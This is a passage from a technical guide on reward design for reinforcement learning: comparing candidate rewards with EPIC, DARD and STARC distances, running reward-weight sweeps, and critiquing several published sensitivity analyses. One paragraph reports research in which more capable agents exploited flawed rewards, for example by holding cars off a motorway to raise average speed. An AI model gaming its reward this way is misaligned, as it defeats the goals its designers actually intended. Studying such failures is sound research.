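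### Duplicate candidates

Language models often write duplicate rewards. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, examined the output of Eureka, a system that uses language models to write and revise rewards. For a simulated four-legged robot, candidates 9 and 15 in the same round differed only in variable names and comments. Both gave 1 point per unit of forward speed and subtracted 0.01 times the sum of the squared actions. Eureka trained a policy for each, and both scored 2.012. Another pair of duplicates both scored 0.059.

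Duplicate reward functions waste training runs and make a policy look more robust than it is. If five of sixteen candidates encode the same objective, a policy that does best under all five has been tested against only one objective.

Yang and colleagues remove such duplicates before training. Their system generates 16 candidates per round, compares the code as text and by meaning, and keeps one at random from any group whose similarity exceeds 0.95. Overall it needed 52.4% as many training runs as Eureka, though part of that reduction came from a better way of tuning the weights.

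This filter doesn't suit a study of reward weights. Two rewards with collision penalties of 1 and 1,000,000 have almost identical code, so the filter could merge them. That does little harm in Yang and colleagues' system, which tunes the weights afterwards. The filter could also fail to merge a pair like the robot's original and shaped rewards, whose code may have little in common.

### How the distances work

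Gleave and colleagues' measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares the numbers that two rewards produce. Its first step removes potential-based shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently at random, A is a random action, and E is the average over them. The formula adds γ times the average reward for leaving s′ and subtracts the average reward for leaving s. Any potential the designer attached to s or s′ appears in these averages with the opposite sign, so it cancels. The last term removes constant shifts.

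In the robot example, assume that every move missing from the table earns 0 in the original reward and only the shaping term in the shaped reward. When averaged over all nine pairs of states, the formula gives the same values for both rewards: −1.03 for depot to corner, 4.97 for corner to door and 2.97 for the alley.

The second step takes a sample of moves, called the coverage distribution, and finds the correlation ρ between the two processed rewards across it. Correlation ignores scale, so this also removes any positive multiple. The distance is

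D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. In Gleave and colleagues' tests on simple control tasks, a rough version of the calculation took 17 seconds.

The nine pairs in the example include a jump from the door back to the depot, which the robot can't make. For a reward written by hand this does little damage. A reward learned from data, however, can give almost any value to a move that never occurred. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore draw the next states from a model of the environment:

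C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state the model predicts after s, and S″ is one it predicts after s′. The rest of the calculation is the same. The result is the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD).

In a simulated robot-arm task, EPIC put a reward learned from preference comparisons slightly closer to the true reward than one fitted to reward labels (distances of 0.165 and 0.182). But the policy trained on the preference-based reward earned 32.8, while the one trained on the label-fitted reward earned 82.3, so EPIC ranked the two rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 and 0.050.

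DARD relies on a transition model that still holds in deployment, which is a strong assumption for pedestrians. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it works badly when neighbouring transitions earn nearly the same reward, because it then measures mostly noise. This is common for robots with short time steps and smooth rewards.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, which also treats redistributed rewards as identical. One version starts with

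C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is the next state the environment produces and V(s) is the average return from s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. It then divides each processed reward by its overall size and measures the gap between the two. In 49,152 comparisons on small random environments, this version correlated with the actual loss at 0.856, against 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

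| Measure | Differences it ignores | What it needs | Proven link to regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Scaling and shaping | Reward values for moves between any two states, possible or not | Upper bound, if the sample covers the best policies' moves |
| DARD | Scaling and shaping | A transition model that holds in deployment | None in the original work |
| STARC | Scaling, shaping and redistribution | Samples from the environment and the value of one fixed policy | Upper and lower bounds for finite states and actions |

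### What a small distance guarantees

Regret is the value lost by using a policy other than the one that is best under the true reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a bound on regret from a bound on reward error. Suppose every policy's expected return differs by at most e between the two rewards. Let π₁ be the best policy under the true reward and π₂ the best under the reward the designer used. Under the designer's reward, π₂ does at least as well as π₁. Switching to the true reward changes each policy's return by at most e, so π₂'s regret is at most 2e.

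The condition covers every policy, including those not yet observed. Skalse and colleagues give this as their reason for not trusting a reward's accuracy on test data. Test data cover only some situations, and optimising the reward moves the policy into others. Optimisation also pushes the policy towards situations where the reward is mistakenly high, so a few rare errors can matter more than the average error.

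Gleave and colleagues tested this with a reward they called Mirage. It matched the true reward everywhere in a maze except near one spot behind a wall, where it was higher than at the real goal. On moves sampled from an expert, the EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.00005, and on random moves it was 0.017. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, while one trained on the true reward scored −5.2. Only a mixture of expert and random moves reached the false goal often enough to raise the distance to 0.397.

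Their theorem deals with this through a condition on coverage. It assumes finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. It also requires a constant K such that, at every time step, neither reward's best policy makes any move more than K times as often as that move appears in the sample. The regret is then at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward. The regret therefore shrinks to zero as the distance does, but the bound is usually far too loose to use as a number. On a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, K can be as large as 40,000 if the sample is uniform. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of +1 or −1, a distance of 0.01 gives a bound of 640,000, although no policy there can lose more than 200.

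Skalse and colleagues object that this bound grows with the size of the reward and not with how much the policies' returns actually vary. For STARC they prove a stronger result. If the second reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d

where J₁ is the expected return under the first reward, the maximum and minimum are over all policies, d is the distance and U is a constant for that environment. They also prove the reverse: some pair of policies always loses at least a fixed fraction L of the same quantity. A large distance therefore means that some choice between policies would go badly wrong, though it need not be a choice the designer faces. Both results assume finite states and actions, and the transition probabilities have to be the right ones.

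In continuous environments, the distance is only an estimate. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues measured a distance of 0.90 between a reward and its shaped copy, where the exact distance is 0. The distance was 1.38 to an unrelated reward and 1.71 to the opposite reward, so the order was right but the numbers were much too large. A rule that treats rewards less than 0.1 apart as the same would have failed to identify the shaped copy as a duplicate.

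The first step of EPIC and STARC is linear, so for a weighted sum a designer can process each outcome's reward once and then compare any two settings of the weights by arithmetic. Suppose the delivery robot's throughput and clearance rewards, once processed, are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The EPIC distance between w = 0.2 and w = 0.32 is then about 0.10, and the Fast policy is best at both. The distance between w = 0.33 and w = 0.34 is only 0.009, but the best policy changes from Fast to Medium and clearance rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The theory still holds, because keeping Fast at w = 0.34 lowers the score by only 0.004. But that score depends on the weights that are in doubt, and a pedestrian would notice the difference in clearance.

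### Rare harms in the sample

These measures depend on the moves in the sample, and when safety data are missing, the sample usually lacks the dangerous ones. For example, two driving rewards might differ only in the crash penalty, which is 100 in one and 1,000,000 in the other. On driving logs with no crashes, their correlation is perfect and the distance between them is zero.

Adding simulated crashes helps, but the measured distance then depends on how many the designer adds. Suppose the rest of the reward varies by about 1 point per step, independently of crashes. If one step in 10,000 is a crash, the distance between the two rewards is about 0.38 (leaving out the shaping step). If one step in 100 is a crash, crashes cause most of the variation in both rewards, and the distance falls to about 0.05. A designer who reports a distance should therefore also report the crash rate in the sample.

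Missing transitions can also distort reward comparisons. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that a 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable moves, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. In a small simulation, they applied EPIC's first step to rewards that differed only by shaping, which should have given identical results. The results were identical when all the moves were sampled, but their standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the moves missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

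Nyanhongo and colleagues propose a measure that averages mostly over moves that tend to appear in the sample, and in their tests it did better than EPIC and DARD on sparse data. They also argue that estimating STARC's value function can take nearly as much computation as training a policy, so STARC would save little. This objection is weaker when the reward is a weighted sum of outcomes, because a designer estimates one value function per outcome rather than one per setting of the weights.

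### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Designers sometimes infer the weights from expert behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain that behaviour. Skalse and Abate used a STARC distance, scaled from 0 to 1, to work out how wrong the inferred reward can be when the assumed model of the expert is slightly off. This error matters because designers may be tempted to judge the other candidates against the inferred reward.

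Skalse and Abate prove that if the analyst assumes the wrong discount factor, such as 0.9 when the expert uses 0.99, the inferred reward can be at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one, however close the two discount factors are. On their scale, 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees between the two rewards. The theorem applies to any environment where actions make a difference and any model of behaviour that is unaffected by potential-based shaping, which includes the standard models. They prove the same for a small error in the transition probabilities, if the model is unaffected by redistribution.

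The robot example shows why. Suppose the corner has a potential of 1,000, the other states have 0, and the shaping uses γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.9 the shaped and unshaped rewards produce identical behaviour, so no observer could tell which one the robot had. At γ = 0.99 the corner route still has the higher return under the unshaped reward, 9.9 to 7, but under the shaped reward its return is −80.1 and the alley is better. An analyst using the wrong discount factor has to give the same answer for both rewards, and that answer can't be close to correct for both.

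A third theorem concerns small errors in the observed policy. If behaviour in the model changes continuously with the reward, and the set of possible rewards includes every reward of some fixed size, then two policies can be almost identical while the rewards behind them are nearly opposite. Roughly, someone with a very weak preference acts much like someone with the opposite weak preference.

These are worst cases. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of them. A weighted sum of a few named outcomes is one such restriction because it rules out arbitrary shaping. The restriction works only if the expert's real reward is in the set, which is hard to know for a clinician or a driver. An inferred reward is probably best treated as one more candidate, and the designer should infer it again under several discount factors to see whether the weights change.

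### When to compare and when to train

Most of the evidence for these distances comes from tests where the true reward was available. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for offline evaluation in that setting. A designer without ground-truth safety data can measure only how far the candidate rewards are from each other. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards by distance and giving more credence to large groups, because several methods arrived at a similar answer. That is reasonable if the methods are independent, which sixteen rewards from the same language model are not.

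*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the preference-ordering check to compare two rewards across a varied set of recorded runs, because training policies in its environments would take too many resources. This check is easier to explain to stakeholders than a correlation between processed rewards, but its result still depends on which runs are in the set. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) ranks ways of comparing two rewards from weak to strong. The weakest checks only whether the best action under one reward does well under the other. This is the most relevant comparison for someone choosing a single policy, but it involves finding the best policy, which usually requires training.

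A distance check is worth doing when there are many candidate rewards, when a language model or a learning algorithm produced them, or when one training run takes days. The designer should use a sample that mixes competent behaviour, random behaviour and staged accidents, and should drop only candidates that are provably equivalent to another. The designer can group the rest by distance, then train a policy on at least one candidate from each group and on a second from each of the largest groups as a check.

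Training on equivalent rewards can still produce policies that perform differently. In one of Wulfe and colleagues' tasks, policies trained on the true reward scored 9.6 and those trained on a shaped copy scored 12.0, both measured by the true reward. The designer should therefore keep the easiest version to learn from in each set of equivalents and use the same shaping for every other candidate.

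If the candidate rewards differ only in one or two weights, or if training a policy in simulation takes minutes, the designer should skip the distance and train policies. The same applies when the candidates differ mainly in how they treat a rare harm, because the distance then mostly reflects how many accidents happened to be in the sample.

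## Retraining the policy under varied weights

In a weight sweep, designers train a new policy at each of several planned reward-weight settings, then run all the policies through the same tests to see which outcomes change. Without retraining, new weights change only a policy's score. At least two of the published sweeps described below probably did little more than rescore a finished policy.

### Weights, ranges and steps

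Only the ratios between weights matter, so one weight can stay fixed. The delivery robot's designers could hold the weight on throughput at 1 and vary the weight on clearance from 0.25 to 1, which covers the same trade-offs as varying w from 0.2 to 0.5. The size of the rewards can also affect training, so the designers should rescale the whole reward at each setting to keep its typical size constant.

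Equal steps between weights suit a narrow range, but equal ratios work better when the upper limit is more than about ten times the lower one. For example, the crash penalties that matched human crash rates on a 10 km trip ran from 25,000 to 800,000. Five equally spaced values would begin with a roughly ninefold jump from 25,000 to 218,750, which could hide a breakpoint, and end with an increase of only about a third. Equal ratios give roughly 25,000, 59,000, 141,000, 336,000 and 800,000.

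Training at five weights locates a breakpoint only approximately. If the robot's designers train at w = 0.2, 0.275, 0.35, 0.425 and 0.5, they get Fast at the first two settings and Medium at the other three, so the breakpoint is between 0.275 and 0.35. Training once more at 0.3125 gives Fast again, which halves the interval to between 0.3125 and 0.35.

A clearly unreasonable setting, such as a clearance weight of zero, is also worth including as a check on the sweep. The robot should get visibly worse at keeping its distance. If it doesn't, the sweep is probably broken, and flat results elsewhere in it are not evidence that the policy is insensitive to the weights.

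### How many seeds

Training twice with the same reward and different seeds can give quite different policies, and a sweep has to separate that variation from the effect of the weights. If s is the standard deviation of an outcome across seeds and d is the smallest difference worth detecting, a standard rule of thumb for the number of seeds per setting is

n = 16 · (s/d)²

This gives about a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

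Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-GAT-Follow*, trained a simulated robot to follow one person through a crowd. Its success rate had a standard deviation of 3.3 points across five training seeds, so detecting a 5-point difference would take about 7 seeds per setting. Mohamed, Shafea and colleagues (2026), in *A reinforcement learning-driven adaptive hybrid PLC-RF communication architecture for IoT-based smart metering*, trained an agent to choose whether a smart meter sends its data by power line or by radio. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.74 points across ten seeds, so detecting a 5-point difference would take about 49 seeds per setting. With five seeds per setting, the smallest reliably detectable difference is about 6 points for the robot and 16 for the meter.

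Test episodes are a separate source of error. If a policy succeeds 80% of the time, 100 test episodes give a standard error of 4 percentage points and 2,000 episodes give 0.9. More episodes measure one policy more precisely, but they don't show what a different training seed would have produced. A hundred episodes are also too few to measure rare harms, since 100 episodes without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3%.

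### What to record

For each run, the designers should save the policy, the weights as the algorithm received them, the seed, the discount factor and the full learning curve. They should report the results for every seed, including failed runs. Above all, they should record each outcome separately and unweighted, so they can compute any policy's score under any weights without retraining.

Scoring each policy at the weights used in other runs helps check the training. Suppose a run at w = 0.4 produces Fast, which scores 0.66 at that weight, while Medium, from the run at w = 0.5, scores 0.70 at w = 0.4. The run at 0.4 then failed to find the best policy, so the designers shouldn't attribute Fast's behaviour to the weight.

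There is a similar check on direction. Let π be the best policy at some weight wᵢ and π′ the best at a higher weight wᵢ′, with the other weights fixed. Each does at least as well as the other under its own weights, and adding those two inequalities gives

(wᵢ′ − wᵢ) · (Jᵢ(π′) − Jᵢ(π)) ≥ 0

With perfect training, raising the weight on an outcome never makes that outcome's total worse. If clearance falls when its weight rises, the cause is seed noise or a training problem. The rule covers only the term that the weight multiplies. Clearance is only a surrogate for collisions, so a higher weight on it can still produce more of them.

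### Designs and what they cost

The simplest design starts from the nominal setting (the weights the designers would otherwise use) and changes one weight at a time. A grouped design changes related weights together, such as all the safety terms. A random design draws new values for all the weights in each run, and a full grid tries every combination. The table shows how much training each design requires with five varied weights and five seeds.

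| Design | Weight settings | Training runs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, five levels | 1 + 5 × 4 = 21 | 105 | Joint effects |
| Two groups, five levels | 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 | 45 | Opposite effects within a group |
| Corners and centre | 2⁵ + 1 = 33 | 165 | Changes at intermediate values |
| Random, 100 settings | 100 | 500 | Narrow regions between samples |
| Sobol indices, N = 128 | 128 × 7 = 896 | 4,480 | Where the breakpoints are |
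| Full grid, five levels | 5⁵ = 3,125 | 15,625 | Changes between levels |

At two hours a run, one machine would finish the one-at-a-time design in about nine days and the full grid in three and a half years.

The robot example shows what the design that uses less compute misses. Suppose the robot's designers add a third outcome, smoothness, on which Fast scores 0.4, Medium 0.6, Slow 0.8 and Stop-and-go 0.2. Throughput keeps a weight of 1, and the nominal weights are 0.25 on clearance and 0.2 on smoothness. The designers then raise each of those two weights by 50%.

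| Clearance weight | Smoothness weight | Fast | Medium | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.055 | 0.995 | Fast |
| 0.375 | 0.2 | 1.0925 | 1.0825 | Fast |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 1.095 | 1.055 | Fast |
| 0.375 | 0.3 | 1.1325 | 1.1425 | Medium |

Slow and Stop-and-go score lower throughout. A one-at-a-time sweep covers only the first three rows, so neither weight appears to matter. It misses the fourth row, where pedestrians get much more room.

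Varying the two weights together would have revealed this effect. Lowering the throughput weight by a third would have revealed it too, because that produces the same ratios as raising the other two by half. Designers who vary one weight at a time should therefore also vary the reference weight, which adds four settings if each weight is tested at five levels. But neither method would reveal an effect that appears only when one weight rises and another falls.

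For five weights, the best first design is probably the corners and centre. It takes 165 runs and covers every combination of low and high values, and the centre shows whether something different happens in between. The designers should drop any corner that nobody would defend, and can then use 125 runs for a five-by-five grid of the two weights that mattered most. A random design may work better with 500 settings and one seed each than with 100 settings and five seeds each, because a statistical model fitted to all the runs averages out much of the seed noise. The designers still need to repeat a few settings to measure that noise.

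### Sobol indices

Variance-based indices, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol introduced, divide the variation in an outcome among the weights. Let Y be one outcome, such as clearance, and let the weights vary independently over their ranges. The first-order index of weight i is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | wᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | wᵢ] is the average outcome at a given value of wᵢ, taken over all values of the other weights. The total index also counts every joint effect that involves weight i:

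Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | all weights except wᵢ]) / Var(Y)

In the robot's four settings, clearance is 0.3 three times and 0.7 once, so its variance is 0.03. Average clearance is 0.3 at the low clearance weight and 0.5 at the high one. The variance of those two averages is 0.01, so S = 1/3. The smoothness weight also has S = 1/3. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the two weights, so each has T = 2/3.

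To estimate the indices, the designers draw two batches of N random settings. For each of the k weights, they copy the first batch and replace that weight's values with those from the second, which makes N(k + 2) settings in all. The total index for a weight is half the average squared difference in Y between a run and its altered copy, divided by the variance of Y. N is often in the hundreds, and at N = 512 the method would take 17,920 runs, more than the full grid. The designers can use fewer runs by fitting a statistical model to a few hundred and computing the indices from the model, but the indices are then only as accurate as the fit.

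Seed noise inflates these estimates. If each run has its own seed, a run and its altered copy differ even when the altered weight has no effect. When seeds cause as much variance as the weights do, such a weight gets a total index of about 0.5. Averaging several seeds per setting reduces this error. The indices also depend on the ranges the designers chose, and they assume that the weights vary independently. That assumption fails once the designers have excluded unacceptable combinations.

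### Three recent sweeps

Lee and Kong (2025), in *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, trained a simulated car to recover from a skid on a slippery road and steer around obstacles. The reward has a safety term for distance from obstacles, a progress term, an auxiliary term for stability and comfort, and a final reward of +50 for recovering or −50 for crashing, spinning or leaving the road. They varied the weights on the first three terms one at a time and tested each policy on 100 episodes.

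| Weight | Low setting | Nominal | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety distance (0.4, 0.8, 1.2) | 78% | 81.8% | 65% |
| Progress (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) | 59% | 81.8% | 73% |
| Auxiliary (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) | 38% | 81.8% | 66% |

Halving the safety weight made no clear difference, since the success rate changed by 3.8 points, about the standard error for 100 episodes. Raising it by half cut the success rate by almost 17 points. Lee and Kong suggest that the heavier weight made the car too cautious while recovering from the skid. The fixed crash penalty may also have contributed, because a heavier weight on distance makes a crash count for relatively less. Lee and Kong report only success rates, so it isn't clear whether the car kept further from obstacles. They also don't say how many training seeds they used for the sweep.

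The auxiliary weight had the largest effect, although it mostly rewards ways of driving and a designer would hope it had little influence on results. The nominal setting had almost no room to improve. Obstacles completely blocked the car's path in 87 of its 500 test episodes, so no policy could have succeeded much more than 82.6% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues retrained their robot with one group of rewards (target-following, safety or visibility) raised by 20% at a time, and once more with every step-by-step reward multiplied by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. They tested each policy with 10 seeds of 200 episodes. The nominal policy succeeded in 83.1% of episodes, the visibility-heavy one in 81.0% and the randomly weighted one in 80.2%. The target-heavy policy fell to 73.2% and the safety-heavy one to 65.0%, and both collided more often.

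Those ten seeds set up the test episodes, not the training runs. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained on the nominal reward with five seeds. The five runs averaged 79.7%, and the 83.1% in the sweep was the best of them. Compared with that average, the visibility-heavy and random policies were slightly better, the target-heavy policy was about two standard deviations worse, and the safety-heavy policy was more than four worse. The safety-heavy policy's drop therefore looks real, though one training run isn't enough to confirm it. As in the skidding car, the collision penalty stayed fixed while the penalty for closeness rose. Part of the closeness penalty applies when the robot is within 0.8 m of the person it is supposed to follow closely, so raising it also discourages the task. A single random draw of weights gives very little information about the rest of the range.

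Mohamed and colleagues changed four reward coefficients one at a time, by 25% and 50% in each direction, and retrained four learning algorithms at each of the 16 settings. PPO, the algorithm they recommend, was 93.78% accurate at the nominal weights and between 84.96% and 92.88% accurate at the other settings. DDQN was more accurate than PPO at 6 of the 16 settings. DDPG was 81.48% accurate at the nominal weights, but at nearly every other setting it chose the same channel almost every time. Testing only one algorithm could therefore have made the reward look robust or fragile, depending on the algorithm.

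Mohamed and colleagues conclude from a sweep of the reward coefficients that PPO is robust to them. But when they trained PPO at the nominal weights with ten other seeds, its accuracy averaged 75.13%, lower than at any setting in the sweep. The sweep apparently reused the one seed that had done best, and changing the seed affected accuracy more than changing any coefficient by half. The sweep also left out the weight on packet loss, which they describe as the main objective.

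In the first two studies, the nominal weights had a higher success rate than every alternative. In the third, they gave PPO its best accuracy, although DDQN did better at several altered settings. One would expect the nominal weights to have an advantage if designers tune the nominal setting, or pick its best run, but try each alternative only once.

### Comparing total reward across weights

Wushishi, Hussain and colleagues (2026) trained a defender for industrial networks in *Co-ADAM* that chooses how much to rely on decoys, firewalls and other measures. For their sensitivity analysis, they halved and doubled each reward weight. Doubling the weight on attack mitigation raised the total reward by 122.2%, and halving it lowered the total by 61.1%. The share of attacks averted was the same at every setting.

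The reward adds 1.5 times the mitigation rate at each of 100 steps, which comes to 116.5 points at the average rate of 0.7769. This is 122.2% of the total reward after penalties, which was 95.36. If the defender behaves exactly as before, doubling the weight raises the total by 122.2% and halving it lowers the total by 61.1%. The new weights alone therefore explain both figures, without any change in the defender's behavior.

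An unchanged mitigation rate could be evidence of robustness to the reward weights if Wushishi and colleagues had retrained the defender at every setting, but that seems unlikely. Ten seeds at fixed weights gave mitigation rates with a standard deviation of 0.05, so retrained defenders would have differed at least slightly. The paper's conclusion that the reward isn't sensitive to fine tuning probably rests on one set of behaviour scored with different weights.

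The same problem can affect a measure that looks independent of the reward. Mohamed and colleagues count a choice as correct if it matches the channel with the higher reward, so changing a latency weight can change the right answers. DDPG sent nearly everything through one channel at all four altered settings of the power-line latency weight, yet its accuracy fell from 80.66% at the lowest weight to 67.32% at the highest. The packet loss and delay of the chosen channels could have been compared across the sweep, but the results for the altered settings don't include them.

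### Scaling every reward together

Babel, Vanderpool and colleagues (2025), in *Can one-step reinforcement learning guide optimal timing for PEG and tracheostomy*, used the records of 263 patients with severe brain injuries to compare early, standard and delayed placement of feeding and breathing tubes. They estimated a value for each timing from a reward that combined length of stay, complications, readmission and death. In one test, they scaled all the rewards up and down by 50%, and early placement still ranked first.

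Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the ranking of policies. Retraining with all the weights scaled this way can therefore reveal a programming error or a numerical problem in training, but it can't show whether the weights matter.

The reward components were also varied one at a time. For feeding tubes, early placement led the next-best timing by about 210 points, and the most influential component changed that lead by about 29. For breathing tubes, the lead was only 86, and one component, the penalty for each day before the breathing tube could come out, changed it by about 44. With fixed records and treatment groups, the values are linear in the weights, so the changes add up. The three largest changes for breathing tubes total about 63, which would still leave early placement ahead.

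Varying the reward for survival within plausible bounds changed the lead by about 8 points for feeding tubes, the second-largest effect. Babel and colleagues gave it a low starting value, though. They subtract 10 points for a death, add 5 for survival and subtract 1 for each day in hospital, so a death instead of survival counts the same as 15 extra days in hospital. In the same records, delayed feeding tubes were associated with 67% lower odds of death than early ones, though a patient has to live long enough to receive a late tube. Raising the penalty for death a hundredfold would have been a much harder test of the recommendation.

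### Policies that never retrained, and safety layers

Huang, Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Objective Optimization for Data Center HVAC Systems*, applied a learned controller to the cooling of a data centre in Guangzhou. In a simulator, they tried eight combinations of the weights on energy and cost, up to twice their nominal values, and five values of the penalty for unsafe temperatures, from 0.07 to 8.8 times nominal. All 13 settings cut cost by 34.5% and energy use by 35.2%, with differences below 0.01 percentage points, and none led to temperature violations.

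Huang and colleagues explain the similarity of the 13 retrained policies by the physics of the plant. Energy use and electricity cost both fall when the plant draws less power, so their relative weights have little effect on the best action. The temperature stayed well inside its limits, so the safety penalty never applied. Both points are reasonable and could explain the similarity.

The nearly identical results in Huang and colleagues' weight sweep are hard to explain if they retrained the policy for each set of weights. When they trained the same algorithm twice with the same weights and different seeds, the cost reductions differed by 3.6 points, several hundred times the spread in the sweep. They also describe the sweep as evaluating "the converged SAC target policy" (SAC is the learning algorithm), which suggests a single finished policy. Most likely they changed the weights without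 retraining.

The controller also had a safety layer, which stayed on throughout and replaced commands outside fixed limits before they reached the equipment. The layer could hide differences in safety, though it can't explain the identical costs. In the two-seed comparison, the policies issued 1,814 and 623 commands outside the limits, but the layer intercepted all of them, so both policies recorded no violations. In a sweep, the designers should count interceptions at every setting and repeat the tests in the simulator with the layer off. The tests with the layer on show how safe the whole system is, and the repeat tests show how the weight affects the policy itself, which matters if the layer fails.

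### Judging candidates before the learner is competent

Even a properly retrained policy can give misleading results if the designers stop training too soon. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared candidate rewards at different stages of training. They paused a run, copied the whole learner, trained each copy briefly under a different reward and scored all the copies with the same measure of success. Because the copies start from the same state, differences in early luck don't affect the comparison.

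In the main task, a simulated robot arm learned to open a cabinet under three candidate rewards. Early in training, the ranking was unstable or favoured a dense reward, one that gives frequent credit for partial progress. Later, a reward closer to the real task consistently ranked first. A designer who shortened every run to save compute could have chosen the wrong reward.

When Wu and colleagues trained on the task reward from the start, eight seeds averaged a peak success of 0.215 and a final success of 0.022. Starting with the dense reward and switching to the task reward after a short warm-up raised these averages to 0.389 and 0.163, but doubling the warm-up reduced them to 0.233 and 0.089. This partly supports the staged crash penalties that Knox and colleagues proposed, though the best schedule differed between sets of rewards and the results varied widely between seeds.

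Wu and colleagues trust a ranking only when the winner's margin is clear and repeated copies agree. Designers without ground-truth safety data may have no agreed measure of success to rank by, but they can still check that each outcome has stopped changing and compare the policies at several points near the end of training. If the order of the policies is still changing at the last checkpoint, the sweep is unfinished.

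The results of a sweep can also change if the agent later becomes more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on flawed rewards in simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar management and a video game. Some of these rewards included the right outcomes but gave them the wrong weights. The researchers varied the agents' abilities, including network size, training time and how finely the agents could act. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and did worse by the true one, and in some cases the change was abrupt. In one traffic task, the flawed reward was average speed. Larger networks learned to keep cars from joining the motorway, so the traffic already on it moved fast while the cars trying to join were left waiting.

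A sweep's results apply to the network size, training length and set of actions that the designers used. Changing any of these can move a breakpoint or create a new one, even if the reward weights stay the same. A sweep on a small network may miss behaviour that a larger one would learn. After any substantial upgrade, the designers should rerun at least the nominal setting, the extremes and the settings on either side of each breakpoint.

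## Finding the best policy for every weight at once

A weight sweep finds the best policy only at the few weights it tests. If the reward is a weighted sum and the designers know each policy's average outcomes, they can find the best policy at every weight with school algebra, because each policy's score is a straight line in the weight.

### The delivery robot's weight map

Fast scores 0.9 on throughput and 0.3 on clearance. With a weight of w on clearance, its total score is

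0.9·(1 − w) + 0.3·w = 0.9 − 0.6w

The other policies work the same way.

| Policy | Score at weight w | Where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.9 − 0.6w | w below 1/3 |
| Medium | 0.7 | w from 1/3 to 2/3 |
| Slow | 0.3 + 0.6w | w above 2/3 |
| Stop-and-go | 0.5 | nowhere |

The best available score at each weight is the highest of the four lines. It starts at 0.9, falls to 0.7 at w = 1/3, stays there until w = 2/3 and climbs back to 0.9 at w = 1. The curve is piecewise linear (made of straight pieces). It is also convex (it only bends upwards), because a line with a larger slope can overtake one with a smaller slope as w grows, but not the reverse. The breakpoints are the bends, where two scores are equal, so 0.9 − 0.6w = 0.7 gives w = 1/3 and 0.3 + 0.6w = 0.7 gives w = 2/3.

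Fast, Medium and Slow are nondominated because each is best for at least one allowed weight. If the allowed range is narrowed to between 0.2 and 0.5, the weights implied by the operator and the pedestrians' group, only Fast and Medium are ever best. Stop-and-go is dominated whatever the value of w.

Suppose the designers move w from 0.32 to 0.34. The best score falls only from 0.708 to 0.700, but clearance jumps from 0.3 to 0.7, the same change that the EPIC distance barely reflected. A similar jump in outcomes can happen at any breakpoint. The two policies' scores tie there by definition, so the best score can't jump, however different their outcomes are. A designer who plotted only the best score would see an almost flat line and might conclude that the weight hardly matters. Plotting clearance and throughput separately against w shows the jump.

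At exactly w = 1/3, Fast, Medium and every random mixture of the two score 0.7. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) point out in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* that a linear objective can leave the best outcome undetermined in this way, and that the best outcome can change abruptly between neighbouring weights. So near a breakpoint, the policy a training run produces may well depend on the random seed.

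The designers can also describe a breakpoint without mentioning w, as the throughput lost for each 0.1 of clearance gained. Switching from Fast to Medium gains 0.4 of clearance and loses 0.2 of throughput, a rate of 0.05. The operator would accept a rate of at most 0.025 and the pedestrians' group would accept up to 0.1, so they disagree about this switch. Switching from Medium to Slow has a rate of 0.2, which neither would accept, so nobody needs to argue about Slow.

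The breakpoints also depend on the units. If the designers had recorded clearance on a scale 50 times larger, the breakpoints would be at about 0.01 and 0.04. A sweep at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on would then find Fast at zero and Slow everywhere else, missing Medium. Lizotte and colleagues show the same problem with drug data. When they multiplied one outcome by 50, the range of weights for one drug became so narrow that a coarse grid could miss it. Their exact method still found every drug, in the same order.

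### Completing the map with a few training runs

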